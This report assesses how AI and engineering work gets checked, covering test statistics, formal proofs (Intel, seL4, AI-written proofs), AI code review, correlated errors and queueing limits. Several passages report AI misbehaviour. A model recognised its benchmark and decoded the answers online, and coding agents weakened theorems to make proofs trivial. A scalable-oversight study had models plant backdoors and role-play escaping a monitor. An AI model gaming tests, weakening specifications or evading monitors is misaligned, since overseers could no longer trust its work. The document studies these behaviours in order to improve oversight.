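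*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports that simple changes to a test's prompt considerably affected how often models cheated. A new version of a model is a larger change. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even a bug fix can introduce a worse fault, so engineers need a long run without failures after the fix before they can trust it. AI developers who replace a model every few months may never build a long record for any one version.

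An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers on the internet and decoded them. The model behaved worse because it was in a test, so the test could overestimate how often it cheats in ordinary work. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, the test would underestimate its cheating rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct either bias.

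A company can avoid part of this problem by checking a random sample of outputs from actual use after the work is done. The system can't tell in advance which outputs someone will check. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate for that period's work is probably below 1%. But this bound assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 90% of errors of every kind, the bound rises only slightly, to 1.1%. If they always miss a certain kind of error, a clean sample gives no information about how common that kind is.

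## How machines check designs: simulation, formal proof and AI-written proofs

Unlike a run of passed tests, a formal proof can rule out even a very rare failure if the specification and the proof's assumptions are right. Engineers also have several automatic tools that fall between ordinary tests and full proofs and save different kinds of labour. With all of these tools, people still have to define what counts as correct and work out why a check failed.

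### From simulation to interactive proof

Simulation is the standard way to check a chip design before manufacture. A program calculates how the design would behave at each clock tick, and a test environment feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares its outputs with those of a reference model. People write the reference model and the test environment, and trace each mismatch to its cause.

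Simulation is also very slow. When Intel checked its Core i7 processor, simulations of the whole chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*). A single simulation would need 30 to 40 years to reproduce one second of the chip's work.

Hardware emulation narrows this gap. Engineers load the design into a machine built from reprogrammable chips, which typically runs it at about a million ticks a second. That is fast enough to start an operating system, so they can test the design with its software. They still have to adapt the design to the emulator, choose what to run and decide whether the result was right.

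Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design always produce the same outputs. Engineers use it to confirm that the netlist still matches the written description. It needs little human work because one version serves as the specification for the other, but it can't find a fault that both versions share.

A model checker explores every state a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property, such as "two devices never control the bus at the same time". If it finds one, it gives the engineer the sequence of inputs that leads there. SPIN, which checked the architecture of the collision-avoidance software for drones, is a model checker. People write the properties and the assumptions about what inputs can occur. Large designs often have too many states to explore, so engineers may search only the first few dozen ticks. Kaivola and colleagues say this bounded search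 was very successful at finding bugs in selected parts of Intel's designs.

When automatic search fails, people can write a proof with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. They break the argument into steps, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. This method can handle designs with any number of states, but until recently it took too much expert labour for most projects.

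### Intel's division fault and the move to proof

In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave about 1.33374. The processor looked up part of each answer in a table, and five of the table's entries were missing. Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. The company eventually offered to replace every affected chip and took a charge of $475 million.

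Intel has concentrated on formally verifying its arithmetic circuits ever since, according to two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). Its main technique is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire, but a symbolic simulator can put a variable on a wire and calculate each output as a formula. For a circuit with two inputs, a and b, one symbolic run might give the formula "a or b, but not both", which replaces four ordinary runs. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and a single symbolic run can cover them all if the formulas stay small enough. The formulas for multiplication and division grow too large, so engineers split the calculation into stages and prove each one separately.

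Intel had usually added such proofs on top of full testing. For the Core i7, it used them as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic instruction. The team still ran early simulations and some stress tests, but it dropped coverage-driven testing of this cluster. The proof work took about 20 person-years, and the team was about as large as one that relied on testing, or perhaps slightly larger.

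So Intel got better checking for a similar amount of labour. Three bugs from this cluster reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than from any other cluster. The project also drew on methods and code from earlier projects, and later projects could reuse its work. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), such proofs had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

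Proving only part of the cluster would have saved little testing. Coverage-driven tests are designed to reach the situations on the engineers' list, but they also find many unexpected faults by accident along the way. If engineers skip the situations they have already proved, they lose those accidental finds. Kaivola and colleagues therefore concluded that mixing proof and simulation on the same part of a design reduces simulation little or not at all. Similarly, a company that adds an automatic check to its AI oversight may save nothing until it trusts the check enough to drop an old one.

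Simulation of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed, for a total of five. Engineers hadn't finished the relevant proof in time for two of them, and the specification was wrong for the other three. In one of those three, engineers had reused a circuit and its specification from an earlier project and overlooked the same intended change in both. In another, the cluster exactly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory system, but the protocol itself gave the wrong result.

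### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 project shows how much work a proof takes when a team has to develop many of its methods first. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a proof that the kernel's C code always follows a precise specification of its behaviour. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof has about 200,000 lines.

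Building the kernel took about 2.5 person-years, including design, documentation and testing. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 went into the proof of this kernel. The researchers expected that a similar kernel would take eight person-years to build and prove, including six for the proof.

| Basis | Building | Proving | Checking ratio |
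|---|---|---|---|
| All proof work on seL4 | 2.5 person-years | 20 person-years | 8 to 1 |
| Without the general tools | 2.5 person-years | 11 person-years | 4.4 to 1 |
| Estimated repeat | 2 person-years | 6 person-years | 3 to 1 |

The estimated repeat has about the same ratio as an ordinary chip project. The comparison is rough because the 2.5 person-years of building include testing and four person-months of writing the specification.

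While proving that the C code matched a detailed model of the kernel, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had turned up in testing, early use or automatic analysis. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the specifications, around half of them to fix errors in the design or algorithms.

Re-proving the kernel after a change could take a lot of work. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

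The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct. It also left out the code that starts the kernel, so the proof covered about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. A fault in any of the unproved parts could still cause a failure.

Even so, seL4 was fairly cheap for software of this quality. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by an seL4 author on the microkerneldude blog, cites an estimate of about $1,000 a line for a rival high-assurance microkernel. It puts seL4 well below that, at two to three times the cost of ordinary software.

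### What AI-written proofs cost

AI systems can now write many of these proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026), an AI system proved 341 of 660 theorems from seL4's proof, or 52%. An earlier system proved 27% of a different sample. Increasing the number of attempts per theorem from 64 to 256 raised the success rate only from 46% to 52%.

On small programs, newer systems succeed almost every time. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, built a system that reserves expensive model calls for the difficult parts of a proof. It proved all 161 problems in one benchmark for about $100 ($0.62 each) and all 189 in another for about $245 ($1.30 each). Each of these problems concerns a single function. On a benchmark drawn from whole code repositories, the system solved at most 26 of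 43 tasks, and ordinary coding agents solved at most three. Proofs about large programs are harder partly because one part depends on facts about many others.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) divides the proof of the seL4 kernel into 70,000 to 140,000 small goals, which allows a rough cost estimate for a program like seL4. At $12.60 per goal, the average reported for another AI prover, the whole proof would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model use. The price per goal is very uncertain. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports an average of about $1.20 per condition for one set of C programs, including preparation. At that price, the total would be $84,000 to $168,000. Both estimates assume the AI can prove every goal. Both totals are probably less than the cost of employing specialists for 20 person-years.

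Two projects have used AI agents to verify complete systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) verifies a small engine that runs JavaScript programs, including the machine code it generates while running them.

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Effort on the proof |
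|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | Two researchers and AI agents, 102 days |
| SafeJIT | 6,476 | 485,000 | 75 | One researcher and AI agents, 29 days |

The AI agents wrote far more proof for each line of code, but the projects needed much less human time. The number of proof lines is therefore a poor guide to human effort. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), an earlier post on the same blog, microkerneldude, criticised papers that use the ratio of proof lines to code lines to measure progress.

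The three proofs also establish different things. The seL4 proof covers everything seL4's C code does but assumes the compiler is correct. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program running on several processor cores, but it doesn't show that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't leak data to another. SafeJIT's proof shows that the engine never crashes, but Ebner had to rely on tests to check that it gives the right answers. The time saved is still too large for these differences to fully explain.

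The xv6 project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich also typed 6,058 prompts, totaling about 160,000 words, and were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the structure of the proof. Ebner wrote only 182 prompts, 68 of which were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" Another prompt led the agent to rework about 28,000 lines of proof, after Ebner noticed on the fifth day that it wasn't using the intended logic.

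AI can greatly reduce the work of proving a program correct and still raise the ratio of checking to building. An AI agent wrote SafeJIT's first engine in under two hours, but the first proved version took about ten working days. At eight hours a day, checking took at least 40 times as long as building. That is five times the ratio for seL4, because AI reduced the work of building even more than the work of proof.

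Updating a proof after the code changes also takes less effort now. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof to 26 new versions of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took about 12 hours. Most of the work was mechanical, since even a small edit moves instructions to new addresses in the compiled program. These results therefore don't show how much work a change as disruptive as seL4's most difficult one would take.

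People are also reading less of the proof. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) describes how researchers let Claude Code write the proof for one stage of a compiler but reviewed the result themselves. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (August 2026), Hickey describes a five-week project in which one person directed AI agents all the way from application code to a processor design sent for manufacture. Nobody reviewed the proofs, and Hickey instead spent time on designs and on deciding what to prove.

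### Checking a proof that is already formal

Hickey could safely leave the proofs unread because a program checked them. Checking all 1.6 million lines of the xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core computer, which probably costs a few dollars to rent for that long.

With machine-checked proofs, mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before any of them can explain why. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a version that Lean can check. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs in the release. OpenAI's November result on the number of operations needed for a Fourier transform also has a machine-checked Lean proof.

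Without a formal version, people have to do this checking. Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a paper on 23 November 2026 with a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. AI generated the main ideas, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them. A computer can quickly check one proposed tree, but the researchers had to establish that the method finds the right tree for every network. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites their paper and solves a related problem, comes with Lean files, so a computer can do much of the work of checking its proof.

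People who read the simplified proof also learn why the method works, which they don't learn from a Lean check. A company that only needs to know whether a program is safe may not care about the explanation, but its engineers probably need to understand that explanation if they will have to change the program later.

Many AI-written results still have no formal version. About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release had some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

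### Proving the wrong thing

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Xena warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before readers can rely on it, and that nobody has yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

AI agents sometimes exploit this weakness. Yao and colleagues found that coding agents facing a hard problem might weaken the theorem or add an assumption that made it trivial. The researchers could catch this because they had fixed the theorem statements in advance. If the same agent writes both the statement and the proof, somebody has to check the statement separately.

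A statement can also go wrong without any cheating. A theorem in the xv6 project described what happens to files after a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The theorem was true but useless, because it didn't cover the files that users had saved. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned about it only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

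SafeJIT's first proof rested on an unrealistic model of the computer. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache, so a program that writes new instructions may have to clear the old copies before running the new ones. The model left out the cache, so the proof succeeded even though the engine didn't account for failures to clear it. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for weaknesses in the safety claim. Within minutes, it found this problem and another optimistic assumption about memory addresses. Once the model of the computer was realistic, the proofs failed at the code that needed fixing.

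At each milestone, Ebner checked that the theorem hadn't changed, that no step of the proof was missing and that the proof used only the expected axioms. These checks are quick, but understanding the theorem takes longer. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70% of the length of the kernel. It also depends on a much longer model of the processor, most of which comes from the organisation that maintains the processor's specification. The top-level specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, and its C code has 8,700.

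In both kernels, the specification that people had to get right was more than half as long as the code. AI can draft a specification, but someone who knows what the system is for still has to judge it. For much other AI output, such as a business plan or a meeting summary, nobody knows how to write a complete formal specification, so human or AI reviewers can only give an opinion.

### Trusting the checker and qualifying tools

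A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Klein and colleagues argued that a bug in their checker was extremely unlikely to affect the result because the part that matters is small. They added that an independent replacement would need only a few hundred lines of code. But in 2026 Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. Running important proofs through a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

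Faults in the surrounding tools can be just as serious. One tool that translated a processor model into Lean left out a pair of brackets and made every floating-point register eight bits wide. If such a mistake makes the modelled hardware behave better than the real hardware, it can hide a fault in the program.

Avionics makers already have rules for deciding how much to trust a tool. Under DO-178C, they must qualify any tool whose output they rely on without checking, at one of five levels. A tool that generates code for level A software needs the strictest level, because it could put a dangerous fault into the aircraft. A testing tool that could at worst miss a fault needs only the lightest. The requirements are somewhat stricter if the maker also uses a checking tool's results to justify dropping another check.

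These rules could make AI-written proofs attractive for aircraft software. If a qualified checker verifies every proof an AI system writes, the system doesn't need qualification, and the maker can freely switch to a newer model. The maker would still have to show that the formal statements match the requirements and justify the assumptions behind the proofs. An AI system that wrote flight software without such a check would itself need qualification, which would be very difficult because nobody can trace its learned parameters to requirements.

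### AI in chip verification

Chip companies mostly use AI for more routine work than proof. In the 2026 survey, the most common uses were debugging, generating tests and test environments, and analysing coverage. Although 82.8% of participants used AI beyond pilot projects, only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Verification Academy lists the main barriers to broader use as integration with existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results or the ability to explain them, and does not include cost.

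The survey defined AI broadly enough to include machine-learning and optimisation methods that chip companies may have used for years, so the 82.8% doesn't mean that most teams use the latest AI agents.

Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging as benefits, but the published findings don't measure AI's effect on the total cost of verification. Even a large improvement in one task may change the total only moderately. In 2020, verification engineers spent 41% of their time debugging. If AI had halved that time and nothing else had changed, the estimated checking ratio for a project with equal numbers of designers and verification engineers would have fallen from about 2.8 to 2.4. If AI had also made the designers faster, the ratio might not have fallen at all.

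## AI systems that review AI work

Most AI output has no formal specification, so a proof checker can't verify it. Companies increasingly ask another AI system to review it. The best evidence on this comes from code review, because software teams already keep records of proposed changes, reviewers' comments and many of the bugs that are found later.

### One review of a pull request

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a service that uses AI agents to review code. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, when a programmer opens a pull request, several agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as a logic error or a security hole. Another step tests the suspected faults against how the code behaves and discards those it doesn't confirm. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings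 by severity and posts comments on the affected lines.

The service doesn't approve or block changes, so a person decides whether to merge them. A review that crashes or runs out of time doesn't block a change either, and the person has to notice that it never finished.

Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports that the average review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, the same money buys 9 to 15 minutes of that engineer's time. Teams can have the service review a pull request again after every update, but they pay for each review.

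At Anthropic, where review had become a bottleneck, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect. The service found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines.

None of these figures measures how many faults the service misses. A reviewer that reports 100 out of 1,000 faults and nothing else makes no incorrect findings but misses 900 faults. The rise from 16% to 54% is in the share of pull requests that received comments, not the share of faults found. The 1% may also be too low, because an engineer who disagrees with a comment can ignore it without marking it as wrong.

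Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. The bug made the tool keep deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

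They later reran the review service on the faulty change, giving it access to all the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. One bug isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, but it shows that the result of an AI review can depend on which model is used.

### Tests with known faults

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, Mining Software Repositories conference, 2026) compared the outcomes of pull requests with different reviewers. Programmers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated agents had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed.

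This comparison is weak evidence about missed faults. A good reviewer may lower the merge rate by finding serious problems, and people may not bother to review changes they expect to reject. Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at 98 unmerged pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments concerned a significant problem. The researchers identified such comments partly by keywords, which can miss useful advice.

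To measure how many faults AI reviewers miss, researchers need changes with known faults. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) comes close by using issues that human reviewers had raised. Current tools found about 40% of them. But a tool can miss one of these issues and still find a more serious one.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, though they used models that are no longer current. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A company that asked its engineers whether the comments were helpful could easily conclude that this reviewer was catching most bugs.

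Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested agents on 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. In its five highest-ranked comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of about $3. If 100 of 1,000 changes were wrong and a reviewer caught 71.9%, about 28 would still get through. This assumes that somebody reads all five comments and recognises the one that matters.

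Yang and colleagues report that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, while people alone would catch half. The figure for people alone is a result of how the researchers built the test. They took half of the bugs from comments that human reviewers had made before merging, and the other half from repairs made after merging, which reviewers had missed.

The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Adding the agent to human review would therefore have caught many of the bugs that people missed, but replacing human review with it would have let through about a fifth of the bugs that people caught. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for agents too.

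Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from two large private repositories at one company, possibly in part because some of the public code was in the models' training data. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the performance gap.

Across the six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and seldom ran the code. In one task, the pull request's description and a comment in the code were both wrong about what the code did, and every model accepted them. A human reviewer who trusted the programmer might have made the same mistake.

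With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using several agents or repeated reviews raised detection by an average of only 2.8 percentage points and cost 3.7 times as much. Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive review raised detection by 5.3 points at similar cost. Anthropic's service may use its agents more effectively, but no published test shows how many more faults it finds for its higher price.

### Why a second checker may add little

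If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through.

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Let d be the share of faults each one misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

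d² + ρd(1 − d).

If each checker misses 10% of faults (d = 10%) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), 5.5% of faults get past both. The second checker misses more than half of the faults that the first missed, although it misses only 10% of faults overall. A company that assumed the misses were independent would expect 10 of every 1,000 faults to escape, but 55 would.

Engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Students at two universities wrote the programs, which decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million random inputs. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the joint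 failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. They needed the smallest circle containing three points but used the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous when the points lie almost in a line.

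Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures among single programs, and the other two programs in a trio usually outvoted it. But the trios that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. Most of these trios probably included two programs with the same fault. Voting therefore protected much better against mistakes peculiar to one program than against mistakes that programs shared.

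Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This happened more often with more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A company that buys the best available models to check each other's work may therefore get less independence than it expects.

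In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is equivalent to. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The nine judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

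Answering questions is different from finding faults, and direct evidence on fault-finding is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the second model may have been a better reviewer. The study is small, and Song could not verify all the records for the original model.

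Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models of similar ability over repeating reviews by one model. On average across the two halves of their test, one review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs. Combining three of its reviews found 60.8%, and combining reviews by three different models found 59.8%. Two of the three models came from OpenAI, so a more varied group might do better.

Reviewers probably gain more independence from using different sources of evidence than from being different models. Two reviewers that rely on the same misleading comment will both approve the code, but a test that runs the code may expose the fault, provided that whoever wrote the test didn't rely on the same comment.

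### When the overseer is weaker

In most of these tests, the reviewer was about as capable as the system or person whose work it checked. AI safety researchers also want to know whether a weaker, trusted system could oversee a stronger one that might try to deceive it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games between an overseer called the Guard and an opponent called Houdini.

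In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong answer on an input Houdini chooses. The Guard inspects the code and wins if it spots the fault. In Debate, the Guard judges between two Houdinis arguing for opposite answers. Mafia is a party game in which players try to identify a secret enemy. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

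The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If Houdini's rating in a game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. The researchers also used a general rating, based on people's votes between models' answers, and estimated how skill in each game rose with this rating.

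They then calculated what might happen if oversight worked in stages. A trusted model would oversee one slightly stronger than itself, which would become trusted and oversee the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of two stages has an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. For each game, the researchers chose the number of stages with the best overall chance of success. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general rating between the first Guard and the final Houdini.

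| Game | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. All four figures are projections from fitted lines, since nobody ran the staged process itself. They are also weak evidence of how often an AI reviewer will catch ordinary bugs, which nobody has deliberately hidden.

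Such games are better for comparing ways of setting up oversight. In Debate, better judges won more often, while better debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, added capability helped Houdini more than it helped Guard. Stronger models won more often as Houdini because they more often produced a working backdoor, though their working backdoors were no better hidden than those from weaker models. A developer could use results like these to choose tasks in which overseers keep pace with the systems they oversee. But the models in these games deceived only because they were told to, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

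### People who check after a machine

When a person makes the final decision, the value of an AI reviewer also depends on how the person responds to it. Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of faults, an AI reviewer misses 28%, and the person fixes everything the AI reports. If the person stays just as careful and the two miss faults independently, 5.6% of faults get through. If the person relaxes and misses half of the faults that the AI overlooked, 14% get through. If the person misses more than about 71% of those faults, the pair misses more faults than the person would alone.

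Fahn and Li argue in an essay that people check something less carefully once an algorithm has checked it, but they don't name the studies behind this claim.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Confirmation bias*. They gave people answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them the model was usually, but not always, right. Doing their own research online made the participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Most professional code reviewers know more about their subject than these participants did, so they may be harder to mislead.

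In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The average loss was not clear in the most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. If the pattern holds for code review, human reviewers could add less as AI reviewers improve, and might sometimes overrule correct findings.

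Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers who received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular parts of the code.

A company can find out how its own reviewers respond to the AI's comments by planting faults in some changes and removing those faults before release. It could also ask some reviewers to record their findings before they see the AI's comments. Planted faults may differ from real ones, but the company would at least learn whether its reviewers had stopped looking for faults.

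### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve a checking process comes from breast cancer screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each examination for risk. One radiologist usually read the lower-risk examinations, and two read the highest-risk ones.

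Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that, in a trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

To calculate these detection rates, the researchers had to count the cancers that screening missed. They included cancers diagnosed after a woman had received a clear result and before her next screening. These were 12% less common in the AI group, although the difference could be due to chance.

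By these figures, the AI group had about 18% more recorded cancers, if the two groups were the same size. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women in that group had that much more cancer to begin with. The radiologists with AI support probably found some tumours earlier, but they may also have found some that would never have caused harm, which raises the detection rate without helping patients.

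Several features of screening made this measurement possible. Radiologists answer much the same question about every examination, and breast cancer changes little from year to year. Biopsies can confirm a suspected cancer, and many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years. The researchers could also compare the AI with established screening practice.

A software company could copy part of this design by randomly assigning pull requests to review with or without AI and counting the bugs that appear over the next year. It would need many pull requests, because few let a serious bug through. Engineers would also have to trace each bug to the change that caused it, and the count would miss bugs that nobody noticed. The AI reviewer might be obsolete before the results arrived. In Yang and colleagues' test, the detection rate rose from 47.7% with a model released in February 2026 to 71.9%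 with one available in July.

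## What happens when output grows faster than review

An AI system can review a change for a few dollars, but a person usually still decides whether to merge it. If AI multiplies the number of changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, human review limits how much faster the team can work.

### Two limits on speed

Suppose checking takes a share s of the work on a project, building takes the rest, and AI makes building x times faster. The project as a whole then gets faster by a factor of

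1 / (s + (1 − s)/x).

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. Checking takes half of project time in chip design, so even instant building would only double a project's speed there. If checking took a fifth of the time, instant building would make the project five times as fast.

The formula assumes that checking takes as long as it did before. If AI-written work took twice as long to check, a project that used to spend half its time on checking would take 5% longer than before, even if building were ten times faster.

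The formula also leaves out the time that finished work spends waiting for a reviewer. In a simple queue, the average time from submission to completed review is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If reviewers can complete 10 reviews a day and an average of 8 submissions arrive each day, the average wait for a completed review is half a day. At 9.5 submissions a day, the wait is two days, so a 19% increase in submissions quadruples the average wait. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

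Delays rise so steeply because submissions arrive irregularly and some reviews take much longer than others. A team with little spare capacity needs a long time to clear the backlog from one busy morning. The formula assumes random arrivals, widely varying review times and one reviewer who takes submissions in order. Real teams share work and set priorities, so their delays will differ from the formula's, but they still rise steeply near full capacity.

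No real review queue grows forever. Authors may wait longer, which delays their work. Reviewers may read less carefully, or some changes may skip review, and both let more errors through. The project may also limit submissions, which can keep out good work along with bad.

### Longer waits

In 2025 Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that the use of AI coding assistants was associated with 98% more merged pull requests, 21% more completed tasks and a 91% increase in review time. The figures came from activity records of about 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. These increases imply about 64% more pull requests per task, so the rise in pull requests overstates how much more work the developers finished.

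The 2026 figures cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over two years and compare low with high AI adoption within the same organisations. According to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer at high adoption. The median time in review was 441.5% longer, or 5.4 times as long. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* warns that the two reports used separate samples, so the increase from 91% to 441.5% is not a precise trend.

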